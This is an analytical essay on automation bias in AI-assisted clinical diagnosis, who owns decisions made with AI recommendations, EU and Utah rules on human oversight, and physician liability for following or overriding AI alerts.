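Physicians follow wrong advice even when they have plenty of time, although poor checking is usually blamed on a lack of it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted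 errors in three of the six recommendations.

Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. These averages include three cases in which both groups received unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the adjusted gap in reasoning scores on the three flawed cases was about 28 points.

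Twelve minutes per case, with references available, is far more time than a ward physician can give an alert. GPT-4o's age matters little here, because the trial tested how physicians respond to a mistake they are shown. A more serious limit is that all the physicians had access to AI, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice left them worse off than no advice.

Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues (2025), in *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)*, interviewed 19 cancer clinicians about a model that predicts death within six months. Before relying on the model, the clinicians wanted to know how accurate it was, what inputs it used and how its developers had built it. FDA recommends showing similar information.

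However, physicians cannot detect some faults by looking at one patient at a time. Sánchez makes this point about the original Epic sepsis model, which hospitals used routinely without recognizing how poorly it performed. Three sepsis alerts in a row would all be false about a third of the time if the model's PPV were 30%, and about two-thirds of the time if it were 12%. A physician who sees three false alerts therefore cannot tell which PPV the model has, and few physicians keep count of false alerts.

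### Being right when the model is wrong

The best-known early experiment on this question is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed written cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

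Participants' diagnostic accuracy was 73.0% without AI. A standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points. A model that the researchers had systematically biased lowered it by 11.3 points, so participants did worse with its advice than with none. Each case included laboratory results, but the task was diagnosis and the explanations concerned the images.

Experience helps physicians catch wrong recommendations, though less than one might hope. Sánchez describes a German-led experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system.

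The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. That 30% error rate is much higher than in real screening, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

Other studies have found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography*, correct feedback raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8, or 9.6 among students. The problem may not be specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to AI.

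*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured over-reliance and under-reliance in the same physicians. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions and then saw a language model's answers with cited sources. They rated whether each source supported the model's answer and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

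Two rates describe how well they used the advice:

- When the physician was wrong and the model right, the physician switched to the model's answer in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%).
- When the physician was right and the model wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%).

Ideally both rates would be 100%. The first shows that under-reliance was common too, since physicians kept a wrong answer in 61 cases after seeing the right one.

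Physicians resisted wrong advice far more often when they thought that none of the cited sources supported it. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 such cases, but in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought that at least one source supported the model's answer. The numbers are small, and physicians already persuaded by the answer may have been more likely to see support for it. Even so, a hospital should not assume that adding references to a recommendation makes it safer.

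Review also loses value if the model's answer partly repeats the physician's own. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight language models on 61 difficult published cases. Each model first worked alone, then saw a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, with an instruction to do its own analysis.

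Expert input that included the right diagnosis raised the share of the models' answers containing it by 20.4 percentage points, partly because the models could copy it. Input that lacked the right diagnosis lowered the share by 5.4 points on average. The loss was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Models also repeated dangerous next steps from the clinician's list. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that expert raters considered potentially fatal, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting repeated 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11%.

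These were simulations with prepared input, not conversations with physicians at work. But a physician who has written "probably dehydration" in the notes, and then sees the same diagnosis in a model's output, may count it as a second opinion when it only repeats the note. AI Consult is open to this problem because it relies on what the clinician writes, while a kidney-injury model that uses only laboratory values and vital signs is not directly exposed to it.

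### Acting on the judgment

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who doubted the model's wrong answer nearly always acted on the doubt. But the study used a quiz, so disagreeing with the model had no consequences. On a ward, a physician who overrides a recommendation may have to write a justification, or may worry about being blamed if the model turns out to be right. Researchers have studied this kind of blame with mock juries.

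Physicians may also accept a correct prediction and change nothing. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) asked 51 US oncologists to read three cases of metastatic lung cancer. The oncologists estimated how long each patient would live and decided whether to refer the patient to palliative care and whether to discuss plans for future care. They then saw a survival estimate from a hypothetical model and answered again.

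The share of accurate estimates (those within 33% of a reference value) rose from 54.9% to 75.8%, but the decisions barely changed. Recommendations to discuss future care changed by 1.3% (two of 153 answers), and palliative care referrals by 0.7% (one of 153).

This is limited evidence of under-reliance because the cases left little room for change. For the patient with the worst prognosis, 98% of the oncologists already recommended the discussion and 94% the referral. For the patient with the best prognosis, a reassuring estimate gave them no new reason to refer. The model was also accurate by design, and the study covered only one type of cancer. Even so, the results show that a hospital cannot assume better predictions will lead to better decisions.

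Physicians changed their plans much more often when the AI proposed specific steps. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), nine primary care physicians wrote management plans for 200 fictional patients. After submitting each plan, the physician saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 3 Flash and could revise it. The share of plans that followed the guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. The grade improved for 25.5% of plans and worsened for 3.0%. Some revisions added laboratory tests, so the study partly concerns laboratory decisions.

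The baseline of 50.5% may partly reflect the choice of cases, since more than half involved hospital or specialist care, outside these physicians' routine work. The largest gain was in specialist cases (from 30.2% to 60.4%). Physicians also write short notes, and a strict grader may count unstated details as omissions. The grader was itself a Gemini model, although it matched physicians' ratings of AI-written plans 89% of the time. Only one physician saw each case. No physicians revised their plans without AI for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

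Nobody planted errors in the recommendations either, so the 3.0% is a poor guide to how these physicians would handle seriously wrong advice. The study is best read as evidence that physicians will act on mostly good advice when it gives them something concrete to add.

In the later Kenyan trial, most of AI Consult's red-alert advice was sound, but experts seldom thought clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were justified.

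### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The best direct evidence is for showing physicians how uncertain a recommendation is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

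The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The traffic light may also work less well in a hospital. It averaged ratings from three language models of different families, none of which had produced the planted errors. All the models might share a mistake that arises naturally, and the light would then stay green.

A model's consistency across repeated runs is another signal. Lopez and colleagues ran each model 20 times per case and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, which reduced the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also recovered accuracy lost to misleading input. Both methods reduce the errors that reach physicians, which may be easier than teaching physicians to catch them.

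The evidence on explanations is mixed. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, the biased model's predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with image-based explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports more favorable results. In that study, 101 US radiologists each assessed 20 cases, either without AI or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The gains from a single diagnosis or a ranked list of five were smaller and could be due to chance.

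Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their claim that the model's reasoning helped radiologists find its errors. When the model was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time if they had seen its reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time if they had seen only its answer. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%). When the researchers analyzed only cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer made a significant difference.

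Radiologists did worst with the ranked list, repeating the model's wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. This result weighs against US device law's more lenient treatment of lists, although the comparison between formats is inexact because the model made different mistakes in each.

There is less evidence for having physicians record their own opinion before seeing the AI's than the idea's popularity suggests. Chanda and colleagues and Bergamaschi and colleagues both used this order, but neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI gave either the first or the second opinion, and physicians did better in both arrangements than with conventional resources. Recording an answer first does not fully protect physicians from wrong advice, since those in the dermatology study gave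 up correct answers they had just recorded. The most certain benefit is that the hospital can see what the AI changed. The hospital also has to keep the recorded opinion from any language model that gives the second one, because the model may copy it.

None of these studies isolates the effect of showing the inputs. There is still a good argument for showing them in laboratory work, where many errors come from a missing result, an old sample or the wrong unit. A physician can spot these at a glance if the values are on the screen. Sánchez hypothesizes that AI has helped most in tasks such as mammography screening because the clinician can easily check the spot that the software marks. The UCLA alert for repeat HbA1c tests, which showed the earlier result and its date, fits this hypothesis.

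Training has the least convincing record. The physicians in Pakistan still followed wrong advice after 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show that training was useless. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports three experiments in which people classified tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Warnings reduced the extent to which participants adopted the AI's bias. The task resembles laboratory work, but the samples, the diseases and the AI were all fictitious, and participants needed no medical knowledge.

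| Remedy | Evidence that it helps against wrong advice | Possible use with the kidney forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Showing uncertainty | One positive randomized trial, with two cues combined | Mark the score as unreliable when an input is missing or a second model disagrees |
| Explanations | Mixed, with no clear fall in wrong advice followed | Name the main reason for the score, without persuasive prose |
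| Own view first | No direct comparison of the two orders | Hide the score for a sample of patients until the physician has estimated the risk |
| Showing the inputs | Little direct evidence, but a strong rationale | Show both creatinine values with their units and times |
| Training and warnings | Positive in an invented task, unproven in physicians | Teach with the hospital's own false forecasts |

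### When the model is better than the physician

Critics argue that physician review may make results worse when the physician is less accurate than the model. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Medical Economics, a trade publication, cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. In the Google study, too, the weakest Gemini model tested followed the guidelines in 71.6% of cases on a larger set of similar scenarios, slightly more than the physicians did with AI's help.

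Simple arithmetic shows when this happens. Let m be the share of the model's recommendations that are right. Let a be the share of right recommendations that the physician replaces with something wrong, and c the share of wrong ones that he or she replaces with something right. Then:

Accuracy after review = m × (1 − a) + (1 − m) × c

Review improves accuracy only if physicians correct more wrong recommendations than they make right ones wrong, that is, if (1 − m) × c is greater than m × a. This condition gets harder to meet as the model improves. For a model that is right 90% of the time, physicians must correct wrong recommendations at more than nine times the rate at which they make right ones wrong. If they correct a third of the wrong recommendations, about the rate in the patient-message study, and make 5% of the right ones wrong, accuracy falls from 90% to 88.8%.

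One reply is that some errors do more harm than others. If following a wrong recommendation is ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the same physicians do far more good than harm. Out of 100 recommendations, they fix 3.3 serious errors, which are as harmful as 33 minor ones, and introduce 4.5 minor errors. This is a good reason to require review before stopping a vital drug, but a weak one when the recommendation is to cancel a duplicate blood count.

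Another reply is that even a physician who is weaker at diagnosis than the model can be a valuable check, because the physician may know facts missing from the record. In a written case, somebody has already gathered the relevant facts for the model. A hospital patient's record is less complete, as the SmartAlert and gene-test projects at Stanford both found. The man's physician might know that he has been vomiting since dawn, or that the nurse drew his blood above a running drip.

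This reply works only if the physician has such facts and uses them. When the physician and the model have the same numbers and the model interprets them more accurately, reviewing every output is likely to add delay and some new mistakes. A hospital would do better to reserve physicians' attention for recommendations that bedside information could overturn, and to ask about that information directly. "Is there a reason to expect this creatinine to be wrong?" is a more useful prompt than "Do you agree?"

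Physicians may also get worse at catching errors as they use AI. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In colonoscopies performed without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their centers introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without a control group, so changes in the patients could explain the fall. If the effect is real and extends to laboratory results, a hospital that tests how well its physicians catch errors when the system launches will need to test them again later.

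## The final decision: when it is the physician's and when it is not

Even a physician who is good at catching errors cannot stop a wrong recommendation if the software has already acted on it or if refusing it was never practical. The record may still name that physician as the person who approved the order. Signing off on a decision puts a name to it, which is different from deciding what will happen to the patient. Usually one person does both, but a senior physician may countersign in the evening what a resident chose at noon, and a nurse may enter an order that a physician gave by telephone.

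A signature tells everyone whom to ask about an order, but it is weaker evidence of who chose it. It makes more sense to call a decision about an AI output the physician's own if it meets three conditions:

1. The physician saw the output while there was still time to act on it or stop it.
2. Declining was a real option, so the physician had the authority, the information and the few minutes needed to say no.
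3. What happened to the patient depended on what the physician chose.

A decision can meet all three conditions and still be bad. If a physician reads "stop ibuprofen", thinks about it carelessly and agrees, the decision is poor but still the physician's own.

### Seven cases

| Case | Seen in time? | Could the physician decline? | Did the outcome follow the choice? | Whose decision was it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
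| Accepting advice to stop ibuprofen after checking both creatinine values | Yes | Yes | Yes | The physician's |
| Clicking to clear the screen | Doubtful | Yes | Only if the click signs an order | Often nobody's |
| Signing an order that the software had already ticked | Yes | Yes, by unticking it | Yes | Partly that of whoever set the default |
| An alert that never fires because the score is below the hospital's threshold | No | No | No | The hospital's |
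| A recommendation that nobody opens | No | Only by opening it | No | Nobody's |
| A repeat test that the software cancels | Only with prompt notice | Only if the physician can restore it | Only if the physician can restore it | The hospital's, unless the physician can restore the test |
| A reflex test | If the order mentions it | If the test is also available without it | If both are true | The physician's or the laboratory's |

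A click made to clear the screen is the hardest case to judge from a log. If the button only closes the window, the click shows only that someone wanted it closed. If the button also signs the attached orders, the physician has authorized a treatment without choosing it. Colleagues could fairly criticize the physician for that, though less so if the hospital had shown the physician forty such windows that morning. Separate buttons for closing and signing would remove much of the doubt.

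The pre-ticked order formally meets all three conditions, but presets can have a large effect on what physicians order, as the anemia order set at Massachusetts General Hospital did on folate tests. A hospital can measure this effect by randomly varying whether the box starts ticked. Suppose physicians keep a treatment for 90% of patients when the box starts ticked, but order it for only 60% when it starts empty. The treatment of about 30 in every 100 patients then depends on whoever set up the screen.

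Thresholds move decisions away from the physician less visibly. If the kidney alert fires at 30% and the man's score is 28%, his physician may never learn that he had a score. In the earlier example of 1,000 inpatients, the middle threshold left ten of the 50 true cases without an alert. The committee that chose that threshold accepted those misses without knowing who the patients would be. The physician still has the creatinine result of 1.2 and is responsible for interpreting it, but not for the missing alert.

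An unopened recommendation is a failure to decide, and whether the physician is at fault depends on where the message went. The physician is at fault if he or she was on duty and ignored the inbox, but not if the message went to a resident who had already moved to another department and had no chance to open it.

Automatic cancellation undoes a choice the physician has already made. SmartAlert and UCLA's HbA1c alert, by contrast, both let the clinician keep the order. A hospital that lets software cancel tests could still leave the decision with the physician by sending a notice and offering a one-click way to restore the test, but only if somebody reads the notice before the morning blood round.

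### Why reflex testing is different from an AI trigger

Who decides on a reflex test depends on how the laboratory offers it. If the test menu offers both "TSH" (thyroid-stimulating hormone) and "TSH with reflex to free thyroxine", a physician who picks the second has chosen to add free thyroxine if TSH is out of range. If the laboratory adds free thyroxine to every abnormal TSH result under a hospital policy, the decision belongs to the people who approved the policy.

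Few physicians would object to either arrangement. The rule is short, so anyone who approves it knows exactly which results will trigger it. The laboratory can often use blood already drawn, and the physician loses nothing by having one more result.

A committee can foresee which patients a reflex rule will select, but it cannot do so for a machine-learning model with 60 variables. It can only learn from trials how often the model is right, so approving the model in advance means accepting an error rate. That may be acceptable for adding a thyroid test, but it is much harder to accept for cancelling a blood count or stopping a drug, where an error can deprive the patient of a test or treatment they need.

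### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can take the blame for a failure even if that person had very little control. This protects the technology and the organization behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system signaled a valve to close, and the operators assumed the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. Many accounts of the accident nonetheless emphasized operator error.

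A hospital could make the same mistake with the man whose creatinine rose. Suppose his score stays just below the alert threshold but appears in an app that physicians rarely open. His kidneys fail, and the hospital's reviewers find that the resident "had access to the prediction". This is true, but it leaves out the committee that set the threshold, the team that put the score in the app and the vendor that built the model.

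Elish's cases come from outside medicine. They show where blame can fall but don't measure how often hospitals misplace it. Her idea still suggests looking for physicians whose names appear on far more decisions than they could have changed.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a more constructive account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which they developed mainly with autonomous weapons and self-driving cars in mind. They argue that people can have meaningful control over a system without approving each of its actions, provided that two conditions hold:

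- **Tracking.** The system responds to the reasons that matter to the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- **Tracing.** At least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do, and understands that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for its effects.

The TSH rule meets both conditions because it responds to the relevant fact and the laboratory can name the people who approved and understood it. Software that cancels repeat blood counts without checking for planned operations fails on tracking, since an upcoming procedure is a good reason to repeat the count. Adding a physician who approves the cancellations without reading them would not fix this.

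This account fits laboratory work well because it explains why some automation is harmless and some human approval is worthless. Its weakness is that it doesn't specify how much the responsible person has to understand. Perhaps nobody can say why a large model gave one patient 30% and another 20%, but a laboratory director who has seen the results of a silent trial knows roughly how often the model is wrong and in which patients. That knowledge seems enough for a model that adds a thyroid test, but probably not for one that changes treatment by itself.

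Defenders of physician approval argue that patients are safer when one identifiable person has to decide. The patient knows whom to ask, and that person could lose their professional license. If a vendor, a committee and a laboratory share responsibility, each may assume that another has checked the recommendation.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) made a related argument about an earlier state pilot, in which an AI system renews prescriptions. It warned that patients who keep refilling a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years, and it recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The board may favor physician approval because it licenses physicians, but its point is sound. A physician who renews a prescription can ask whether the patient should still be taking the drug, which a renewal system may not be set up to do.

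The board's example also shows the limit of this reply, because the protection comes from the assessment, and a physician who approves renewals in bulk provides little more than a name. It is probably best to name two people for each AI output, the physician who responds to it and someone with authority over the thresholds, defaults and automatic rules, so that each answers for what he or she can change.

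### SCHUFA: when the score is itself the decision

European data protection law has dealt with a similar separation between deciding and signing. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company might try to avoid this rule by having software produce a score and an employee sign the outcome. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered such an arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

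The dispute behind the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) began when a woman failed to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA had supplied information about her to the lender. She asked what data the agency held and how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

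As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the dispute was over whether a SCHUFA score could itself be a decision. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that refusing credit is the kind of decision the article covers. The court held that a score can be a decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the German court's account of the facts, in which a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

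Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's main reason, which was that if the score were only a preparatory step, companies could get around Article 22 and people would lose its protection. The bank couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen, and the agency that could explain it would not count as having made a decision.

A hospital that buys a kidney-risk model can end up in the same position. The vendor may insist that the physician decides, while the physician cannot explain the score. If physicians acted on the score in almost all cases, a patient could argue that the score was the decision. The hospital would then need one of the article's exceptions, which for health data generally means the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The usual legal ground for using health data in treatment would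 not be enough.

One argument is that the ruling does not carry over to physicians, because the case concerned credit and the court tied its answer to the facts. Unlike a bank clerk, a physician can examine the patient, repeat the test and ask what has changed since yesterday, and has a professional duty to use that information. The available evidence suggests that many physicians do not simply follow the software. In the later Kenyan trial, clinicians fully followed only 20% of AI Consult's red alerts, far short of almost all cases. There may also be no gap in protection if the hospital built the model itself, because one organization then controls both the calculation and the decision.

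This argument is strong for alerts that physicians often reject but weaker for reassuring scores. If the patient list shows a score of 3% and physicians do nothing for 99 of every 100 such patients, practice matches the score almost perfectly. The hospital could fairly reply that physicians would have done nothing for most of them anyway. This exposes a difficulty with the court's test, because a high rate of agreement may mean that physicians defer to the score or that they reach the same conclusion independently. For example, the original Epic sepsis model often flagged patients whom physicians were already treating, so action and alert coincided without one causing the other.

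A hospital can distinguish the two with a silent comparison group. If physicians treat patients much the same whether or not they see the score, they are not drawing strongly on it. If treatment changes sharply when they see it, and nearly always in the direction of the score, the hospital should take the SCHUFA argument seriously.

When software cancels a test automatically, the SCHUFA argument is unnecessary because no human acts between the software and the result. The only doubt is whether losing one test affects the patient significantly. Losing a duplicate HbA1c almost certainly does not, but losing a blood count that would have revealed internal bleeding does.

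### What the EU AI Act requires

The GDPR restricts certain automated decisions, whereas the EU AI Act of 2024 regulates the systems. Its oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems and fall on two parties. Article 14 binds the provider, usually the maker, which must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning;
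- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it safely.

Article 26 binds the deployer, normally the hospital, which must follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employed physician has no separate duty under either article, although one who runs a private practice would usually be a deployer. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also covers makers established outside the EU if they place AI systems on the EU market.

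These duties support a physician's ability to decline recommendations, but they don't guarantee that a physician makes each decision. Oversight can mean monitoring a system's performance and being able to stop it, so a model that adds tests automatically could comply without a physician approving each one. Neither article mentions time to review an output, so a hospital would have to count that time as part of "necessary support". The duty on automation bias also offers only modest protection, since even physicians with AI training followed wrong advice in experiments.

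Laboratory software that is itself a medical or in vitro diagnostic device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Most software that recommends diagnosis or treatment will meet this test, because the EU generally lets manufacturers assess only the lowest-risk devices themselves. A model that a hospital builds for its own patients under the in-house exemption needs no outside assessment, so it seems to escape the high-risk category. This is odd because such a model may have had less outside scrutiny than a commercial one.

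*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules without rewording Articles 14 and 26.

| Group | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage | December 2, 2027 |
| Medical and in vitro diagnostic devices that count as high-risk (Annex I) | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date, with an unchanged design | Generally never |
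| Systems of that kind intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

Under the exemption for existing systems, a maker that lawfully sells one unit of a kidney-risk product before August 2028 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A private hospital could therefore buy that product in 2030 and have no obligations under Article 26 for it. A public hospital may need legal advice on whether it counts as a public authority for the 2030 deadline.

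Makers and hospitals already have a general duty to support their staff's understanding of AI. The 2026 regulation softened this duty, so they do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

The AI Act sorts product laws into two lists. Makers of products covered by the first (Section A of Annex I) must meet the Act's high-risk requirements as well as the product law. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products covered by the second (Section B). LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical and in vitro diagnostic devices to Section B, as part of a separate package on device law. The 2026 regulation moved only machinery, so both kinds of device remain in Section A.

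The European Union told the Commission to specify by August 2, 2027 where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, so that the Commission can limit the AI Act's overlapping requirements for device makers. This power covers the maker's oversight duties under Article 14 but not the hospital's under Article 26. The maker's duties could therefore narrow while the hospital's remain in full, so the hospital should use the contract to ask the vendor for whatever its physicians need.

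There is also no official standard yet for what adequate oversight looks like. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), European standards bodies missed two deadlines and have published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly gained time. The criticism is apt for human oversight, because the duties have not changed and only start later.

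### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is testing the opposite approach, in which physicians gradually stop approving each decision. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state has allowed Nolla Health's AI to write initial prescriptions for acne under physician oversight. The pilot involves no hospital or laboratory test, but it is a rare program that sets out in advance when physician approval will end.

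ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot that began on October 5, 2026 and has three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 500 or so, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a sample each week.

Only the first stage is physician-in-the-loop. After that, a physician no longer decides whether the patient starts a treatment, but can still stop it or correct the system. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) had objected to this kind of design in May, warning that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

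Some caution is justified, because even if physicians find no serious error in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit with 95% confidence). After 600 prescriptions without a serious error, the limit falls to 0.5%. Checking a weekly sample is also a slow way to find rare errors. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week, 1% of them harmful, and physicians check 20. They would come across a harmful one about every five weeks, by which time the AI would have issued around ten.

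Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. This would be more convincing if the clinicians had chosen a treatment before seeing the AI's, because automation bias may have led them to agree.

However, the Utah pilot covers only adults with mild to moderate acne, and the AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments. Patients can usually stop using a wrong cream easily. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* adds that patients have weekly check-ins and those who do not improve are transferred to a clinician's care.

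Utah shifts responsibility along with the decision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the system and bars it from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm. This sensibly guards against a moral crumple zone, because the physician who samples last week's prescriptions does not become the only person answerable for them. However, the agreement waives only state rules. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that it remains unclear whether the system is a medical device needing FDA review and whether federal law lets an AI prescribe.

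A hospital could automate the cancellation of repeat blood counts in similar stages, since a nurse can usually draw a missed sample a few hours later. Automatically stopping a heart drug because of a prediction about the patient's kidneys is much less suitable, because the patient may have gone a full day without the drug before anyone reviews the decision.

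## Liability for following or overriding a recommendation

Liability is a legal duty to compensate a patient for harm. It depends on what the patient can prove against each possible defendant, not only on who made the decision. A physician, a hospital and a software company can all be liable for the same injury, or the patient may have no successful claim against any of them.

### The legal routes

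Most claims about medical care are for negligence. According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), patients in both the United States and Germany must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. A physician breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonably careful physician would have done in the same circumstances. Neither a bad outcome nor disagreeing with software is in itself a breach.

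The United States and Germany differ mainly in who judges the physician. American lay juries choose between experts hired by each side, while German judges rely heavily on an independent expert appointed by the court.

| Route | Who pays | What the patient generally has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The physician, usually through an insurer | Care below the standard caused the harm |
| Vicarious liability | The hospital | Its employee was negligent at work, even if the hospital did nothing wrong |
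| The hospital's own negligence | The hospital | It chose, set up or supervised the software carelessly |
| Laboratory negligence | The laboratory, or the hospital that owns it | Careless testing, reporting or correction caused the harm |
| Product liability | The software's maker | A defect in the design or the warnings caused the harm |

Many American physicians work in hospitals as independent contractors. A hospital is not automatically liable for their negligence, but in many states it can be if the patient reasonably believed they were its employees.

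Contracts can move the cost from one defendant to another. A vendor may ask the hospital for an indemnity clause, which is a promise to cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues. Vendors may also cap what they owe the hospital or state that clinicians make all medical decisions. The patient has not agreed to these terms and can usually still sue the vendor, but the hospital may end up paying.

### When a physician overrides a correct warning

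Suppose the man whose creatinine rose from 0.9 to 1.2 mg/dL is taking ibuprofen for pain. An alert puts his risk of serious kidney injury at 30% and advises stopping the drug. His physician dismisses the alert and continues the ibuprofen. Two days later the man's kidneys fail and he needs dialysis.

To win against the physician, the man needs an expert to testify that a careful physician would have stopped the drug. Such testimony should not be difficult to get, because ibuprofen can harm kidneys that are already under strain, and the rise in creatinine was visible without any AI. The alert makes it very hard for the physician to argue that nobody could have noticed the problem, although it does not set the standard of care. The best defence is a good reason written down at the time, for example that the man had reacted badly to the alternative painkillers. Arguing that these alerts are usually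 wrong is a much weaker defence, because the physician could have checked this one by looking at two numbers.

Of 100 patients flagged with a 30% risk of kidney injury, 70 will not have the injury, so a physician who overrides such alerts will usually seem to have been right, but a court will see only a patient from the other 30. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* discusses hindsight bias in claims about missed findings and quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to persuade jurors to excuse a miss once they can see the abnormality themselves. A 30% score may likewise look like an obvious warning to people who already know that the kidneys failed.

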